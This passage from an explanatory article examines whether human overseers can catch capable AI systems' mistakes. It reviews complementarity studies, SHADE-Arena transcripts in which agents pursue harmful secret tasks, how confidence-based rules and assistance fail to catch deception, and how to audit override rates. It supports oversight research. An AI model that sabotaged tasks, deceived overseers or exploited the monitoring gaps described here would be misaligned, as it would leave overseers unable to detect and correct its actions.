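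More than nine in ten of these results can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI. Pairs that divided the work did better than those that didn't, which fits the fact-checking experiment, where people did best when they handled only the cases the AI was uncertain about. But the comparison between pairs is exploratory, and the experiments also differed in other ways. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its AI systems are probably well behind current ones.

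*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) objects that the experiments behind the 2024 result did little to let people learn how to work with the AI. An overseer who gets regular feedback might do better than a participant who uses an AI for an hour.

### Can people catch a capable AI's mistakes?

AI safety researchers are particularly interested in complementary performance. If people and AI make different mistakes, combining their judgements might catch harmful AI behaviour that either would miss alone.

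*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions tested scientific knowledge or the reading of long documents, and others asked whether an AI in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. About 420 people recruited online also answered questions and stated their confidence, with at least three people per question.

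The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was almost perfect, tuned their methods on 40% of the remaining questions, and tested them on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and a majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%.

They first tried "hybridization", which chooses between answers that people and the AI gave separately. They converted each side's stated confidence into an estimated probability of being right, then compared three rules for using the human's answer:

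1. Use it when the AI's confidence is below a threshold.
2. Use it when the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human's is above another.
3. Use it when the AI's confidence is below a threshold and no higher than the human's.

The best rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

The study also tested two ways of helping people on the questions where the AI was least confident. With top-2 assistance, people saw the AI's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. With subtask delegation, the AI split a question into about nine smaller ones, the person answered those where the AI's confidence was below 0.8, and the AI assembled a final answer. The next table gives the results for the 122 test questions in this group, counting each person's answer separately.

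| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without assistance | 28.4% |
| People with top-2 assistance | 38.3% |
| People and AI through subtask delegation | 26.3% |
| The AI alone | 37.7% |

The tables in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* show a small fall in human accuracy on these questions with delegation, although Xu and colleagues write that both methods improved it. Delegation helped with factual searches and long documents, but scored 0% on all three sources about deception, which is worse than guessing. The AI had split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the transcript was behaving suspiciously.

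### Auditing the study

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. That alone doesn't show that people had information the AI lacked, because someone answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's mistakes. The factual questions with free-text answers are better evidence, since lucky guesses are rare. People were right and the AI wrong on 12 of these, all simple enough to look up directly. But participants could use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of their information may have come from another AI.

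The evidence for a possible gain is weak. The 0.4-point difference is about four of the 952 questions, and the researchers put their chance of detecting an effect that small at 5.4%, barely above the usual 5% rate of false alarms. For the 122 low-confidence questions, the raw gain is at most two points. The researchers report that the combined answers beat the AI (p < 0.001) when they count each person's answer separately, but they find no significant difference when they use majority answers.

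Better rules might still produce a larger gain. The rules in the study relied on confidence, and on the deception questions the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so a confidence threshold could not reliably separate its mistakes from its correct answers.

The people with top-2 assistance beat the AI by two answers out of 366. Assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, which adds little to what the AI could do alone.

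The study used only one AI, so it can't support a claim about a lasting gain. A follow-up from October 2026 used other models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions related to AI safety. They define two quantities:

opportunity = Pr(human right and AI wrong)

risk = Pr(human wrong and AI right)

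Choosing perfectly between the two answers would improve on the better party's accuracy by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Against Anthropic's Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. In practice, the rules for choosing averaged 0.3 points below the better party across 260 combinations of datasets and methods. Even this average overstates their performance, because the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

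Assistance again made people's mistakes more like the AI's. With a version of subtask delegation that used Google's Gemini, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure would report that assistance had improved oversight, although people were correcting fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers didn't assign assistance at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

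The opportunity was higher than in the earlier study, but Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which their screening models were right less than 70% of the time, so the increase doesn't show that people are keeping up with AI. As models improve, such questions become harder to find, and the opportunity on those that remain is weak evidence of how often people can correct an AI in ordinary use.

### Why oversight is harder to audit than diagnosis or bail

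A physician can talk to the patient, but an overseer reviewing an AI agent's work often has only a transcript that another AI could read too. Sometimes the overseer has outside information. For example, an engineer may know that a colleague had approved a strange-looking deletion. Without such information, the overseer's advantage comes from interpreting the transcript better than current models do.

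Transcripts, like chest X-rays, rarely repeat, so the auditor has to condition on a class of models or on one AI's output. Each new model changes what the auditor conditions on and may remove the overseer's advantage.

Reliable outcomes are also hard to get. A hospital eventually learns, for most patients, whether they bled again, but nobody may ever find out whether a long piece of AI-written code contains a hidden flaw. Researchers work around this by using transcripts in which they know what the AI was trying to do, or at least what it did. SHADE-Arena, one of the sources in the study by Xu and colleagues, gives AI agents a harmful secret task alongside an ordinary one. The study counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed the secret task, and as honest if it completed only the ordinary one. Some "honest" transcripts may therefore contain failed sabotage, and a person who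 noticed it and called the transcript deceptive would be marked wrong. This may be one reason people scored only 42% on these yes-or-no questions.

Errors in the answer key matter more as AI gets better. Suppose an AI is right on 97% of yes-or-no questions and 5% of the answer key is wrong, independently of the AI's mistakes. The AI will disagree with the key on about 7.7% of questions, and the key will be wrong in nearly two thirds of those cases. A person who makes the same mistakes as the key will appear to be correcting the AI.

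Serious errors may be too rare to give an audit enough data. If one agent run in 1,000 involves sabotage, 10,000 reviewed runs will contain about ten cases. Each discordant pair must include one of these cases, so ExpertTest would have at most about ten such pairs. Yet these cases may matter most, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents a few very serious errors can be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average.

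Tests that contain many harmful cases solve the counting problem, but accuracy on them can be misleading when harm is rare in practice. About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena transcripts count as deceptive. A reviewer who flags 90% of harmful runs and 20% of harmless ones would be right about 87% of the cases in such a test. In the 10,000 real runs, the same reviewer would catch nine cases of sabotage and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

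### Override rates as evidence of oversight

Organisations that can't measure outcomes can still count how often overseers override the AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU rule on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, but it does not set an override rate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists override frequency and the error detection rate as possible performance indicators in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention has design problems and shouldn't go into use until the institution has dealt with the risks. So a high override rate can reflect attentive overseers, a bad system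 or both.

Under UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that this might apply if reviewers routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, 2019). The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recent example from recruitment, in which a manager reviews candidates whom the software rates "green" but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. Routine agreement is a warning sign, but the legal test is whether the person considered the case and had the power to change the result.

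An auditor can learn little from the override rate alone. On the 1,000 questions, the overseer overrode the AI 120 times, a rate of 12%, and lowered accuracy from 80% to 78%. Overriding it only in the 60 cases where they were sure would have halved the rate and raised accuracy to 82.4%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

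The share of the AI's errors that the overseer overrides and the share of its correct outputs that they override are more useful rates. In the example these are 25% (50 of 200) and about 9% (70 of 800). To calculate them, the auditor has to check a sample of cases in which the overseer agreed with the AI, because missed errors never appear in a log of overrides. The auditor can then compare the result with that of the AI running unsupervised, which is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to have an overseer at all. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) similarly defines effective oversight by its positive effect on outcomes.

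Planting errors can help when natural ones are rare. The EDPS checklist recommends it where it would not harm anyone, and the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. These tests measure only how well overseers catch the kinds of error that were planted, but they are still better evidence than visible effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal.

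### What to report

Readers need six facts to judge an audit's conclusion. The last column gives them for the emergency-room study by Alur and colleagues, using the version with 1,000 pairs.

| Item | What the auditor should state | Emergency-room study |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning set | The features, class of models or AI output held fixed, with the model's version | The nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score |
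| Payoff | How much each kind of mistake costs | Not needed to test for extra information |
| Timing of the decision | Whether the overseer had seen the AI's output | One recorded decision, possibly made with the score in view |
| Missing outcomes | Which outcomes nobody observed, and what the auditor assumed about them | Returns to other hospitals, and bleeds that stopped untreated at home |
| Discordant pairs | How many there were, and how many favoured the overseer | 44, of which 42 favoured the physicians |
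| Claim made | Extra information, possible gain, actual gain or lasting gain | Extra information |
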